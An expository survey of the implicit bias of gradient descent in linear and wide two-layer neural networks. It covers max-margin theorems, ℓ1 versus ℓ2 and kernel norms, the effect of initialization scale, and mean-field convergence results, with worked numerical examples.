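In a diagonal network, each input coordinate has its own hidden unit, so the coefficient β_j is the product of one inner weight u_j and one outer weight v_j. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives every coordinate. A convolutional network slides a list of weights, called a filter, along the input and then takes a weighted sum of the results. When the filter reaches the end of the input, it wraps around to the start. In a full-length network, the filter is as long as the input.

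The table shows M(x) for inputs with two coordinates, and the singular values of M(x) at x = (1, 2). It also shows the direction that β approaches in each network when the only training point is (1, 2) with label +1.

| Architecture | Rows of M(x) | Singular values at (1, 2) | Limiting direction of β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | (x₁, 0), (0, x₂) | 2 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Fully connected, two hidden units | (x₁, 0), (x₂, 0), (0, x₁), (0, x₂) | √5 and √5 | (1, 2) |
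| Convolutional, full-length filter | (x₁, x₂), (x₂, x₁) | 3 and 1 | (1, 1) |

### Which coefficients need the smallest weights

An earlier paper gives the simplest explanation for these differences. A diagonal network can produce a coefficient of 4 from the weights 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 8, or from 4 and 1, whose squares sum to 17. The smallest sum of squares for a coefficient β_j is 2|β_j|, so the smallest total for the whole network is twice the ℓ1 norm of β. For a fully connected network, it is twice the ℓ2 norm of β. Keeping the sum of squared weights small therefore favours different coefficients in the two architectures.

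Suppose a network must give the input (1, 2) a score of 1. The coefficients (0, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.4) both do this. In the diagonal network, the squared weights must sum to at least 1 to produce (0, 0.5) and at least 1.2 to produce (0.2, 0.4). In the fully connected network, the minimums are 1 and about 0.89.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) connect this calculation to training in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*. They study the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Under their assumptions, the direction of the weights converges to that of a stationary point (a KKT point) of this problem. A stationary point for the weights need not be one for β, so they prove the results for β separately. Fully connected networks of any depth reach the ℓ2 max-margin solution. Two-layer convolutional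 networks with full-length filters reach the max-margin solution for the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier transform of β.

The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a mixture of waves of different frequencies. For two coordinates, it gives their sum and difference, up to scale. The coefficients (1, 1) have a difference of zero, so they contain only one frequency.

The ℓ2 result for fully connected networks holds for a single output. Gunasekar and colleagues note that earlier work on matrices implies that the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values of the coefficient matrix) replaces the ℓ2 norm in two-layer networks with several outputs. Training the coefficient matrix directly gives the Frobenius norm instead.

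These theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that both the weights and the gradient with respect to β converge in direction. Nobody can check these assumptions before training. Yun and colleagues set out to remove them and to replace the separate proofs for each architecture with one argument about M(x).

### Theorem 1: the weights approach singular vectors

As in the linear case, each training example pulls on the coefficients. With the exponential loss that Yun and colleagues use, the total pull is

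g = Σ exp(−y_i f(x_i)) y_i x_i.

Under gradient flow, the weights of a two-layer network then obey

dv₁/dt = M(g) v₂ and dv₂/dt = M(g)ᵀ v₁.

Theorem 1 assumes that the summed training loss falls below 1 and that g converges in direction to a unit vector u. A summed exponential loss below 1 guarantees perfect training accuracy; for logistic loss, the threshold is ln 2. Earlier theorems on homogeneous networks show that, once the loss is below the threshold, the direction of the weights converges and lines up with the direction in which the gradient moves them.

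The limiting directions a of v₁ and b of v₂ must therefore satisfy M(u)b = s·a and M(u)ᵀa = s·b for some number s. This means a and b are a pair of singular vectors of M(u), with singular value s. A matrix usually has several such pairs, so Theorem 1 leaves several candidates for the limiting directions.

For fully connected networks, the structure of M(x) resolves the ambiguity. The gradient changes the inner weights of every hidden unit along the same vector g, so in the limit all these weights are multiples of u, and so is β. As with a linear classifier, only the margin points contribute to the gradient's direction in the limit, which makes β the ℓ2 max-margin solution. The argument works at any depth and does not require the assumption that g converges in direction, because convergence of the inner weights implies it. Yun and colleagues credit Ji and Telgarsky with the first proof of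 this result.

Using exponential loss instead of logistic loss matters little for these limits. The pull of an example under logistic loss is 1/(1 + exp(−z)) times its pull under exponential loss, where z is the score times the label. This ratio is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.993 at z = 5 and 0.99995 at z = 10. Since z eventually becomes large for every example, the two losses eventually weight the examples in almost the same way. Gunasekar and colleagues expect their theorems to extend to logistic loss for this reason, though they don't prove it. The losses differ more early in training. At z = −5, the pull is 148 under exponential loss but only 0.993 under logistic loss, so runs with several training points can follow different paths at first.

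### Theorem 2: the ℓ1 norm at depth two

Theorem 2 covers networks in which M(x) = U₁ diag(Sx) U₂ᵀ, with U₁, U₂ and S fixed. This means that M(x) has the same singular vectors for every input, and its singular values are, up to sign, linear in the input. Diagonal networks have this form with S equal to the identity. Convolutional networks with full-length filters also have it, with S proportional to the Fourier transform. Fully connected networks do not, because the singular values of M(x) all equal the Euclidean norm of x, which is not a linear function of x.

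For a diagonal network, the theorem requires each coordinate's inner weight u_j to start larger in absolute value than its outer weight v_j. Training leaves u_j² − v_j² unchanged because both squares change at the same rate. The inner weight therefore never reaches zero, and the coordinate keeps responding to the gradient. Yun and colleagues use this to prove that the loss goes to zero at least as fast as a constant divided by t, without assuming that the network ever classifies the training set correctly.

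Some condition like this is necessary. If u_j = 1, v_j = −1 and the pull on that coordinate stays positive, both weights shrink towards zero and their product never becomes positive. Setting the outer layer to zero and drawing the inner weights at random from a continuous distribution avoids the problem with probability 1.

If g also converges in direction, then β converges to the direction of a stationary point of

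minimize ‖β‖_{2/L} subject to y_i(β·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i,

for a diagonal network with L layers. At depth two, this is the ℓ1 norm. The problem is then convex, so every stationary point is a best solution and the network reaches the ℓ1 max-margin solution. On the single point (3, 4), for example, a diagonal network ends at the same direction as coordinate descent. For a convolutional network, the theorem applies the same norm to the Fourier transform of β.

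The proof of the ℓ1 result compares growth rates. Late in training, the coefficient β_j grows at a relative rate of about twice its pull, so a coefficient with a stronger pull eventually becomes much larger than the rest. All the coefficients that are nonzero in the limiting direction must therefore have equally strong pulls, and no other coefficient can have a stronger one. These are the first-order conditions for the ℓ1 problem. With (1, 2) as the only training point, the pull on the second coefficient is always twice that on the first, so only the second is nonzero in the limiting direction. If the training set also contains (2, 1) with label +1, the two points can balance each other and the solution is proportional to (1, 1).

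The result is weaker for networks with more than two layers, because the ℓ_{2/L} penalty is no longer convex and the first-order conditions don't limit the loss gradient for a coefficient that is zero. For a three-layer diagonal network and the single training point (1, 2), β proportional to either (1, 0) or (0, 1) meets the conditions, and the theorem doesn't determine which one training reaches.

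The version of the paper published at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) claimed that Theorem 2 did not need to assume that g converges in direction. Yun and colleagues later withdrew this claim because their proof inferred the convergence of g from the convergence of the weights, a step they now say was not fully correct. The problem arises, for example, at a coordinate whose two weights both become negligible relative to the others. The alignment condition there reduces to zero equals zero, so it does not constrain the pull on that coordinate. The corrected theorem still assumes that g converges in direction, but it improves on the result of Gunasekar and colleagues by proving that the loss goes to zero and that the weights converge in direction.

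Later work closes this gap for diagonal networks of depth two. If δ_j is the constant difference u_j² − v_j², then ½ arcsinh(2β_j/δ_j) changes at a rate equal to the pull on coordinate j. This makes training a mirror flow, a version of gradient flow in which the pulls add up in a transformed copy of the coefficients. Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, prove that the coefficients of such a flow converge in direction to a max-margin solution. The norm depends on the shape of the transformation for very large coefficients, and here it is the ℓ1 norm. Their theorem covers logistic loss and does not assume that g converges in direction, but it requires the max-margin solution to be unique.

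### Theorem 3: a single training point

With one training point x, the pull g always points along x or directly away from it, depending on the label, so its direction cannot fail to converge. Theorem 3 uses this to give a complete result for every two-layer network of the form v₁ᵀM(x)v₂. If the inner weights start out larger than the outer ones along each singular direction of M(x), the loss goes to zero and the weights converge in direction to the top singular vectors, those with the largest singular value. (When several singular values tie for the largest, as in the fully connected network, the limit is a combination of their vectors.)

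The theorem also applies to convolutional networks whose filter is shorter than the input, which neither Theorem 2 nor the earlier work covers. With a filter of length one, β converges to the direction of yx, the ℓ2 solution. With a filter of length two, β converges to a blurred copy of the training point if its neighbouring entries tend to have the same sign, and to a sharpened copy if they tend to have opposite signs.

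For example, if the training point is (1, 2, 0, 0) with label +1, the network with a filter of length two approaches the direction (4, 5, 2, 1). This direction has positive coefficients on the last two coordinates, which were zero in the training data, while the ℓ2 solution, (1, 2, 0, 0), gives them coefficients of zero. Yun and colleagues remark that when the filter length is between one and full length, the limit is hard to describe as the max-margin solution of any common norm.

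For a diagonal network, we can write down the whole path. Take the training point (1, 2) and start both inner weights at a and both outer weights at zero. The coefficients are then

β₁ = (a²/2) sinh(2τ) and β₂ = (a²/2) sinh(4τ),

where τ is the accumulated pull, which grows throughout training. Their ratio β₂/β₁ is 2 cosh(2τ). It starts near 2, the ratio in the ℓ2 solution, and grows without limit towards the ℓ1 solution, in which β₁ is zero.

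The loss does not appear in these formulas. With one training point, it determines only how quickly and how far the network moves along the path. Squared error with a target of 1 stops the network when the score reaches 1, whereas logistic and exponential loss keep it moving forever.

### Squared loss: the starting scale stays in the answer

Stopping at a score of 1 makes the result depend on a. With a = 0.01, the network moves far along the path before the score reaches 1, and it ends at about (0.004, 0.498), close to the ℓ1 solution (0, 0.5). With a = 1, the score reaches 1 almost at once, and the network ends at about (0.19, 0.41), close to the ℓ2 solution (0.2, 0.4). Both networks fit the training point exactly.

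Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out this dependence for any number of training points. Their diagonal network uses a difference of squares for each coefficient, β_j = p_j² − q_j², with all the weights starting at α. If training reaches an exact fit, it is the fit with the smallest value of

Q_α(β) = α² Σ q(β_j/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

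For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the ℓ2 solution. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α goes to zero the ranking of solutions approaches that of the ℓ1 norm. A large α puts training in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little relative to their starting size that the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point.

At depth two, an exponentially small α is enough to get close to the ℓ1 solution, and Woodworth and colleagues show that some problems need one that small. At depth three or more, α only needs to be polynomially small. They also found that a small α can reduce the number of examples needed but slows training, because weights that start close to zero take a long time to begin growing. When only r of d coordinates matter, the ℓ1 solution needs on the order of r log d examples to predict well, whereas the ℓ2 solution needs on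 the order of d.

Theorem 5 extends these results to every network covered by Theorem 2 whose matrices are real, and shows that training reaches an exact fit. The outer layer starts at zero and the inner weights start at α times a chosen vector w̄. For a diagonal network of depth two, the solution minimizes Σ|β_j| as α goes to zero and Σβ_j²/w̄_j² as α goes to infinity. The relative sizes of the initial inner weights therefore affect the solution in the large-α limit but not in the small-α limit.

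For example, with the training point (1, 2), a target of 1 and w̄ = (4, 1), the solution is (0.8, 0.1) for very large α and (0, 0.5) for very small α. The two networks rely on different coordinates despite having the same data, loss, architecture and starting proportions. At depth three, the starting proportions matter even as α goes to zero, because the norm becomes Σ|β_j|/|w̄_j|, and the same start leads to the solution (1, 0).

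Theorem 6 gives explicit formulas for the final weights of any two-layer network of this kind trained on a single point, and the diagonal path above is a special case. By Theorem 7, fully connected networks of any depth converge to the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm as α goes to zero, provided the loss goes to zero.

The scale α is not the only part of the starting point that matters under squared loss:

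- **The balance between layers.** *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) finds that making one layer's starting weights much larger than the other's also pushes a diagonal network towards the lazy regime. A small scale produces the ℓ1 solution only if it shrinks fast enough to offset the imbalance.
- **The number of hidden units.** Woodworth and colleagues analyse a network with k hidden units per coordinate and random starting weights. The products of inner and outer weights partly cancel, so the initial coefficients grow only like √k, while the sum of the squared weights grows like k. A very wide network can therefore be in the lazy regime even if its initial output is close to zero.
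- **The sign of the coefficient.** *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies vanishingly small starting weights in a more general class of two-layer diagonal networks. The result is a modified ℓ1 norm that can penalize positive and negative coefficients by different amounts.

### The experiments, and how long the limit takes

Yun and colleagues tested the regression formulas on the single point (1, 2) with target 1. They trained fully connected, diagonal and convolutional two-layer networks from four random directions, with initial weights chosen so that all three architectures started from the same coefficients. With both α = 0.01 and α = 1, the networks followed different paths and ended close to the solutions that Theorem 6 predicts. The final coefficients depended less on the starting direction at α = 0.01. The formulas are proved for gradient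 flow, and the experiments show that gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 stays close enough to gradient flow for them to hold.

The paper tests no out-of-distribution inputs, and its experiments have no test set of any kind. They compare learned coefficients with predicted ones.

The classification experiment used the training points (1, 2) with label +1 and (0, −3) with label −1. The max-margin directions are the same as in the table. After two million steps, with a loss of about 10⁻⁵ or less, the coefficients still depended noticeably on the starting weights, although in theory these should not affect the final direction.

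The formulas for a single training point show why. The ratio β₂/β₁ depends only on the score divided by a², and under exponential loss the score is the logarithm of 1/loss, so it grows slowly as the loss falls. At a loss of 10⁻⁵, the score is 11.5, which gives a ratio of about 480 for a = 0.01 but only 4.8 for a = 1. With a = 1, a ratio of 20 requires a score of 204, or a loss of about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹.

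Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, prove a general version of this for diagonal networks of depth D trained with exponential loss from a large starting scale α. The classifier stays at the ℓ2 solution while log(1/loss) is much smaller than α^D, and begins to leave it only when the two become comparable. During this transition, if the set of margin points stays stable, the classifier passes through the same family of solutions between ℓ2 and ℓ1 that Woodworth and colleagues found for squared loss. Some of the limiting behaviour appears only when the loss is far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. In simulations on very small problems with moderate starting scales and realistic losses, the classifier matched neither the ℓ2 solution nor the infinite-time limit.

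Convergence to the limit can also be slow outside diagonal networks. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that two mirror flows can have the same max-margin limit even though one takes exponentially longer to approach it.

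## Proofs for very wide two-layer networks: the work of Chizat and Bach

A linear network can only learn one coefficient per input coordinate, but adding a ReLU between the layers lets the score be a nonlinear function of the input. Chizat and Bach show which function training selects when the hidden layer is infinitely wide, and their result resembles the one for diagonal networks. Training both layers maximizes the margin under a norm like ℓ1, which favours functions built from few hidden units. Training only the outer layer maximizes it under a norm like ℓ2, which favours functions that draw on all the units.

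### From a list of units to a distribution

Chizat and Bach write the score as an average over the m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/m) (φ(w₁, x) + … + φ(w_m, x)), with φ(w, x) = b max(0, a·x + c),

where w = (a, c, b) collects all the weights of one unit. Dividing by m keeps the score finite as m grows. No two units share a weight, so their order is irrelevant, and a network is just a set of m points in the space of possible weights. As m grows, the points blur into a distribution μ and the average becomes an integral,

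f(x) = ∫ φ(w, x) dμ(w).

This is the mean-field limit, a term from physics for describing many particles by their overall density.

The score is linear in μ but not in the weights. Take two networks with one unit each and a single training point, x = 2 with label +1. The first network computes max(0, x) and the second computes −max(0, −x). Their scores on the training point are 2 and 0, and their logistic losses are 0.127 and 0.693, which average 0.41. The two units have opposite weights, so averaging the weights gives a network that always outputs zero and has a loss of 0.693. Mixing the distributions instead, with half the mass on each unit, gives a score of 1 and a loss of 0.313.

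A convex function's value at the midpoint between two points is never more than the average of its values at those points. The training loss is therefore not convex in the weights, but it is convex in μ for any convex loss function and any training set.

### How training moves the distribution

Gradient descent still acts on the weights, so convexity in μ does not by itself guarantee a good result. At any moment, each training example has a relative pull p_i, which under exponential loss is exp(−y_i f(x_i)) divided by the sum of these terms over all examples. Every unit then moves uphill on the same landscape,

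V(w) = Σ p_i y_i φ(w, x_i).

A unit responds to the other units only through the scores on the training inputs, which determine the pulls. (Chizat and Bach maximize minus the logarithm of the loss. Gradient flow on this objective follows the same path as gradient flow on the loss, but on a faster clock.)

The Wasserstein distance measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Moving a share q of the mass over a distance s contributes qs², and the Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest possible total. Under gradient flow on the weights, μ follows the path of steepest descent with respect to this distance, called a Wasserstein gradient flow. A mixture would let mass disappear in one place and reappear in another. Under gradient descent, the parameters "certainly do not teleport" (*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, 2026) but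 travel through all the weights in between. A flow of this kind can have resting points that are not global optima.

Theorem 2 shows that, over any fixed stretch of training time, a sufficiently wide finite network stays as close as desired to the infinitely wide one. Chizat and Bach note that they could add an error estimate, but it would grow exponentially with training time.

### Projecting the units onto a sphere

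Each unit has a length r and a direction θ, which is a point on the unit sphere. Because φ is homogeneous of order 2, the unit contributes r² φ(θ, x) to the score. We can therefore, without changing any score, represent the network as a distribution ν of mass on the sphere, with mass r² at the point θ for each unit.

In these coordinates, a unit's direction moves uphill on V along the sphere. Its mass grows at the relative rate 4V(θ), so the growth compounds. If V(θ) is negative, the mass shrinks.

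The max-margin problem is to find a distribution ν on the sphere, with total mass at most one, that maximizes the smallest value of y_i f(x_i). Each of these values is linear in ν, so the problem is convex and every local solution is a global one. However, the problem has infinitely many unknowns, and the number of candidate directions needed to cover the sphere with a grid grows exponentially with the input dimension.

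### The variation norm and the kernel norm

The variation norm of a function, written F₁, is the least total mass that produces it:

‖f‖_F₁ = the smallest ν(sphere) for which f(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) dν(θ).

The mass of a unit is the sum of its squared weights, so this norm is also the smallest average sum of squared weights with which a very wide network can compute f. It is the counterpart of the ℓ1 norm of β for diagonal networks. For a given function computed by a unit, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the norm of the inner weights equals the absolute value of the outer weight.

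A small example shows how few units the solution can need. Take the training inputs 1 and −1 on a line, with labels +1 and −1. Up to a positive factor, the F₁ max-margin classifier is

f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, 1 − x).

It uses only two of the infinitely many available directions. Its slope is 2 between the training points and drops abruptly to 1 beyond them.

The kernel norm, written F₂, fixes the inner weights in advance. Let τ be the uniform distribution over inner weights (a, c) of length one, and write

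f(x) = ∫ g(a, c) max(0, a·x + c) dτ(a, c).

The kernel norm of f is the smallest possible root mean square of g. The variation norm corresponds, up to a factor of two, to the smallest possible mean of |g|.

For example, with only 1,000 directions, setting g to 1 everywhere gives a mean of 1 and a root mean square of 1. Setting it to 1,000 in one direction and zero elsewhere also gives a mean of 1, but the root mean square is then 31.6. As the number of directions grows, concentrating g on one of them makes the kernel norm larger and larger, while the variation norm stays the same. According to Bach and Chizat, the kernel norm is infinite for any function that cannot be differentiated at least d/2 times, where d is the input dimension. In high dimension, even a single ReLU unit has an infinite kernel norm because of its kink.

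### Theorem 3: the conditions and the result

Theorem 3 concerns an infinitely wide network that trains both layers by gradient flow. Some of its conditions concern the set-up:

- The function φ is homogeneous of order 2 and has a smoothly varying gradient. For every unit, another unit exists with exactly the opposite output.
- The loss has an exponential tail. It does not have to be convex.
- The network can fit any labels on the training inputs.
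- The units start out in all directions on the sphere.

The other conditions concern the training run. The relative pulls p_i must converge, and so must the distribution of mass over directions once the total mass is rescaled to one. If all the conditions hold, the limiting distribution solves the F₁ max-margin problem.

This is stronger than Lyu and Li's result for homogeneous networks, which only guarantees a KKT point of a nonconvex problem. But Chizat and Bach assume the two kinds of convergence and say that proving them is an open question. Their assumption about the pulls resembles the assumption that the total pull converges in direction, which Yun and colleagues had to add back to their theorem.

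The condition on the starting directions is necessary in some form. If all units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the network acts as a single unit. A single unit can only output one sign, so it cannot separate 1 from −1 in the example above. Gaussian starting weights, which are common in practice, cover all directions in the infinite-width limit. Unlike a linear classifier, a wide network can converge to different limits depending on its starting weights.

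Corollary 4 extends the result to finite networks. Under the same assumptions, their normalized margin approaches the largest possible F₁ margin as width and training time go to infinity, in either order. The corollary gives no width or time that suffices for a given accuracy, and guarantees for networks of a specific width need different proofs.

### Why the flow finds the global solution

Suppose the relative pulls have settled, so that the landscape V no longer changes. If V is 0.5 at one direction and 0.4 at another, the masses there grow like exp(2t) and exp(1.6t). If the two masses start equal, the first is about 55 times the second at t = 10 and about 3,000 times at t = 20. In the limit, all the mass lies where V is largest. Units near the peak cannot drift away because they move uphill. But growth only multiplies mass that already exists, so some units must start near the peak, wherever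 it turns out to be. The condition on starting directions guarantees this.

Meanwhile the total mass and the score of every training example grow without limit. Because the logistic loss has an exponential tail, the gradient then comes increasingly from the examples with the smallest margin, as it does for linear classifiers.

In the limit, therefore, mass lies only where V is largest, and only the margin points have any pull. These two properties are the optimality conditions of the convex problem, so any distribution that meets them is a global solution. In the example with inputs 1 and −1, the two points have equal pull, which makes V largest at exactly the two directions in the solution. If one point had a lower score than the other, its pull would be stronger, and the units that raise its score would grow faster until the scores were equal again.

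The mechanism is the same as for diagonal networks, where a coefficient with a stronger pull outgrows the rest. The analysis is harder here because a continuum of directions replaces the separate coefficients, and units can also move between directions.

### The ReLU needs a separate theorem

Theorem 3 requires a gradient that varies smoothly with the weights, which the ReLU does not have. When the boundary of a hidden unit crosses a training input, the unit switches on or off for that input and the gradient jumps. The gradient is also undefined for a unit whose inner weights are all zero. Theorem 3 does cover the squared ReLU, max(0, a·x + c)², with output weights fixed at +1 or −1.

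Theorem 5 is a first step towards the ordinary ReLU. Chizat and Bach start every unit with inner and outer weights of equal length. Training preserves this balance, so the inner weights never all reach zero. They also replace the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs, so a unit's boundary crosses only a tiny amount of data at a time. The labels must be a continuous function of the input, which leaves a gap between the classes. The theorem uses exponential loss and again assumes that the pulls and the distribution of mass converge.

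It also assumes that the landscape V and its gradient converge, and that the limit of V has no kinks. Chizat and Bach call this assumption "arguably too strong" and point out that it fails if the pulls end up on isolated inputs.

This can happen in very simple cases. Suppose the inputs with label +1 fill the interval from 1 to 2 and those with label −1 fill the interval from −2 to −1. The F₁ max-margin classifier is the same as for the two points 1 and −1, which are still its only margin points. If Theorem 5 applied, all the pull would end up on these two isolated inputs and V would have kinks. That contradicts the assumption, so Theorem 5 cannot cover this example. For ordinary ReLU networks trained on a finite dataset, the max-margin result is therefore a well-supported prediction but not a theorem.

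### Training only the output layer

If the inner weights are frozen at random values, gradient descent on the outer weights approaches the ℓ2 max-margin solution, as it does for any linear classifier. As the number of frozen units grows, the ℓ2 norm of the outer weights becomes the kernel norm, so the limit is the F₂ max-margin classifier.

This is a kernel support vector machine, a standard method that predates deep learning. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. Here it is the average of max(0, a·x + c) max(0, a·x′ + c) over random inner weights. The classifier has the form

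f(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + … + α_n k(x, x_n),

with one coefficient per training example, so a computer can find it by solving a convex problem with n unknowns. Bach and Chizat know of no comparable method for the variation norm.

When only the outer weights train, each grows at a rate that does not depend on its current size, so a unit with a pull of 0.4 ends up with about 80% of the weight of a unit with a pull of 0.5. When both layers train, each unit's contribution compounds, so the weaker unit's share goes to zero.

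For the training inputs 1 and −1, the kernel solution is a smooth curve. If we scale it to take the values 2 and −2 there, its slope falls gradually from about 2.2 at the centre to about 1.5 far away, whereas the slope of the F₁ solution drops from 2 to 1 at the training points. The two classifiers assign the same labels along the whole line, but their scores differ.

Chizat and Bach also prove that, with exponential loss and step sizes that grow with the weights, the margin gap here shrinks like 1/√t for a fixed number of units. They prove a similar rate, log t/√t, for an intermediate case in which each unit keeps its starting direction and only its length changes. This case leads to the variation norm, because the mass r² still compounds. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of units, but since the units cannot turn, the network may need exponentially many of them in high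 dimension. They give no rate for the full problem, in which units both turn and grow.

### A bound that depends on the hidden dimension

The choice of norm affects how well the classifier predicts new examples from the training distribution. Suppose the inputs have d coordinates but the label depends on only r of them, or more generally on an r-dimensional projection of the input. For each r, Chizat and Bach take the projection that keeps the two classes furthest apart and write Δ_r for the smallest distance between projected points of opposite classes.

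Theorem 8 bounds the error rate of the F₁ max-margin classifier. If every input has length at most R and the classes in the training set are always at least Δ_r apart in this sense, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error rate is at most

(C/√n) (R/Δ_r)^((r+3)/(2−ε)) + √(log B / n) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of training examples, ε is any number between 0 and 1, C depends only on r and ε, and B grows only logarithmically with R/Δ_r. (The printed theorem reverses the inequality for the training set, but the proof uses the direction given here.) For the F₂ classifier, Chizat and Bach prove the same bound only with r = d.

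With r = 2, d = 15 and ε close to zero, the exponent is about 2.5 for the variation norm and 9 for the kernel norm. Halving the distance between the classes therefore multiplies the first term by about 6 for the variation norm and 512 for the kernel norm.

The proof first constructs a function of the r useful coordinates that separates the classes, then shows that a network with moderate norm can approximate it. The variation norm needed is the same whether or not the other d − r coordinates are present, because all the mass can be on units that don't depend on them. This guarantees a large margin, which implies a low error rate by a classical theorem. The kernel norm differs because its units have random directions, and almost all of them depend on the irrelevant coordinates.

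The bound's trend is more useful than its numerical value. In the main experiment below, R is at most 1.94, Δ₂ is 1/8 and n is 256, so the first term is about 59 times the unspecified constant C. An upper bound on an error rate is uninformative once it exceeds one. A larger upper bound for the kernel classifier also doesn't prove that it performs worse, so Chizat and Bach rely on experiments for that claim.

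The theorem also applies only to new inputs drawn from the training distribution. It bounds the probability of error under that distribution, so reversing the correct label of every input in a region where the distribution has no mass would not change the bound. Even within the distribution, a classifier with a 1% error rate may be wrong on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data.

The ability to ignore coordinates helps on unfamiliar inputs if the ignored coordinates are noise that grows at test time, but it hurts if the few coordinates that separate the training classes most widely stop predicting the label. Later work uses the max-margin theorem to prove that trained networks can come to rely on few input directions. Theorem 8 does not distinguish between the helpful and harmful cases.

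### Experiments with 1,000 hidden units

Chizat and Bach tested these predictions on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units, the case their theory covers least well. The first two input coordinates fall in one of nine small disks, arranged in a 3 × 3 grid. Each disk has radius 1/8, and neighbouring centres are 3/8 apart, which leaves a gap of 1/8 between disks. Each disk has a randomly chosen label that all its points share. Any further coordinates are uniform noise between −1/2 and 1/2, so the label depends only on the first two, whatever the input dimension.

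In this experiment with two-dimensional inputs, training both layers gave decision boundaries made of straight segments, and training only the outer layer gave smooth ones. The boundaries differ because a function with a small variation norm can consist of a few units, each contributing one kink, while the kernel norm rules out isolated kinks and leaves a smooth blend of many units.

In higher dimensions, Chizat and Bach compared test errors averaged over 20 runs, first varying the number of training examples with d = 15, then varying d with 256 training examples. Training both layers gave lower errors than training only the outer layer. The error after training both layers still depended on d. They reconcile this with the theorem by noting that R grows like √d. The test inputs came from the same nine disks and the same range of noise as the training inputs, so these results do not show how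 either classifier performs on other inputs.

Chizat and Bach also trained both layers at different widths and measured the resulting F₁ margin, with 30 runs per width, d = 15 and 256 training examples. The experiment illustrates Corollary 4, in which the margin approaches its maximum as the width grows.

**A run that starts in the lazy regime.** Another run used two-dimensional inputs, a small initial step size, and very large starting weights, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 40. Multiplying all the weights by 40 makes the score 40 times as sensitive to a given movement of the weights, so a given change in the score requires 40 times less movement. Because the weights are also 40 times larger, that movement is 1,600 times smaller relative to them. The units barely change direction, and training is in the lazy regime.

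The linear model that approximates the network in this regime has a kernel called the tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on two inputs respond to small changes in all the weights. It differs from the F₂ kernel because the inner weights also move a little. The classifier first approached the max-margin solution for the tangent kernel. The weights kept growing until the linear approximation failed, and the classifier then moved to the F₁ max-margin solution.

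This was a single run, but it shows that one network can pass near two different max-margin solutions, only the second of which Theorem 3 describes. Moroshko and colleagues proved that a similar sequence occurs in diagonal networks, where reaching the final solution could require a loss too small to attain. A practitioner who stops training early, or starts from large weights, may therefore end up with the kernel-like classifier even though both layers were trained.

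Bach and Chizat studied the effect of width in a different setting, with squared loss and fresh data at every step. They trained "student" networks to match the labels produced by a smaller "teacher" network with a few ReLU units. With two inputs and a teacher of four units, students with 100 or 1,000 units recovered the teacher's units. A student with five units could fail, although five are enough to copy the teacher exactly.

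Chizat and Bach trained student networks of different widths on 100-dimensional inputs, using a teacher network with ten units. They counted a run as successful if the squared error fell below 0.001 within 10,000 steps. Over 30 repetitions for each width, the success rate quickly approached 100% as the student grew beyond ten units. This suggests that moderate widths can be enough in favourable cases, though it does not test the logistic max-margin result.

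### Later work on convergence and speed

Chizat and Bach left open whether the flow converges, how long it takes and how many units the network needs. Later work has made progress mostly by changing the loss, the training rule or the data.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026), in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, extend Chizat and Bach's theorem that if a Wasserstein gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. Their version covers sigmoid units, smooth relatives of the ReLU such as GELU, and a single layer of attention. For every distribution that does not minimize the loss, they construct an "escape region" of weights where units would grow forever. If some units start in that region, the flow cannot converge to that distribution.

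Petit and colleagues still assume that a limit exists, which cannot hold for logistic loss on separable data because the weights never converge. Chizat and Bach avoided this problem by rescaling the distribution, but their theorem also assumes that the rescaled distribution has a limit.

For squared loss, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) prove convergence in a restricted setting in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*. The network is an infinitely wide ReLU network, the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere, and the loss must start out small enough. The loss then falls with training time t at least as fast as a constant times t^(−(γ + s)/(s − 1)), where s = (d + 3)/2, d is the dimension of the sphere and γ measures the smoothness of the starting distribution. For d = 3 and γ = 2, this bound is proportional to t^(−2.5).

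The theorem assumes that the output weights are non-negative and that the target function takes the same value at x and −x. Chizat and colleagues write that no one had previously proved convergence in this setting, even without a rate. In simulations with one-dimensional spheres and 800 units, the loss also went to zero from starting points that the theorem does not cover. They still suspect that the starting point may need some restriction, because finite ReLU networks can have local minima that are not global.

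Adding noise to the weights during training makes the analysis easier. *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) proves that the noisy flow converges exponentially fast to the global minimum of its objective. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) gives a simpler proof of convergence rates, and *Particle Dual Averaging* (2020) analyses a related method with discrete steps. But the noise adds a term to the objective that is lower when the units are more spread out. Some perfect fits therefore have a lower objective value than others, so these rates do not measure how fast the implicit bias of ordinary gradient descent takes effect.

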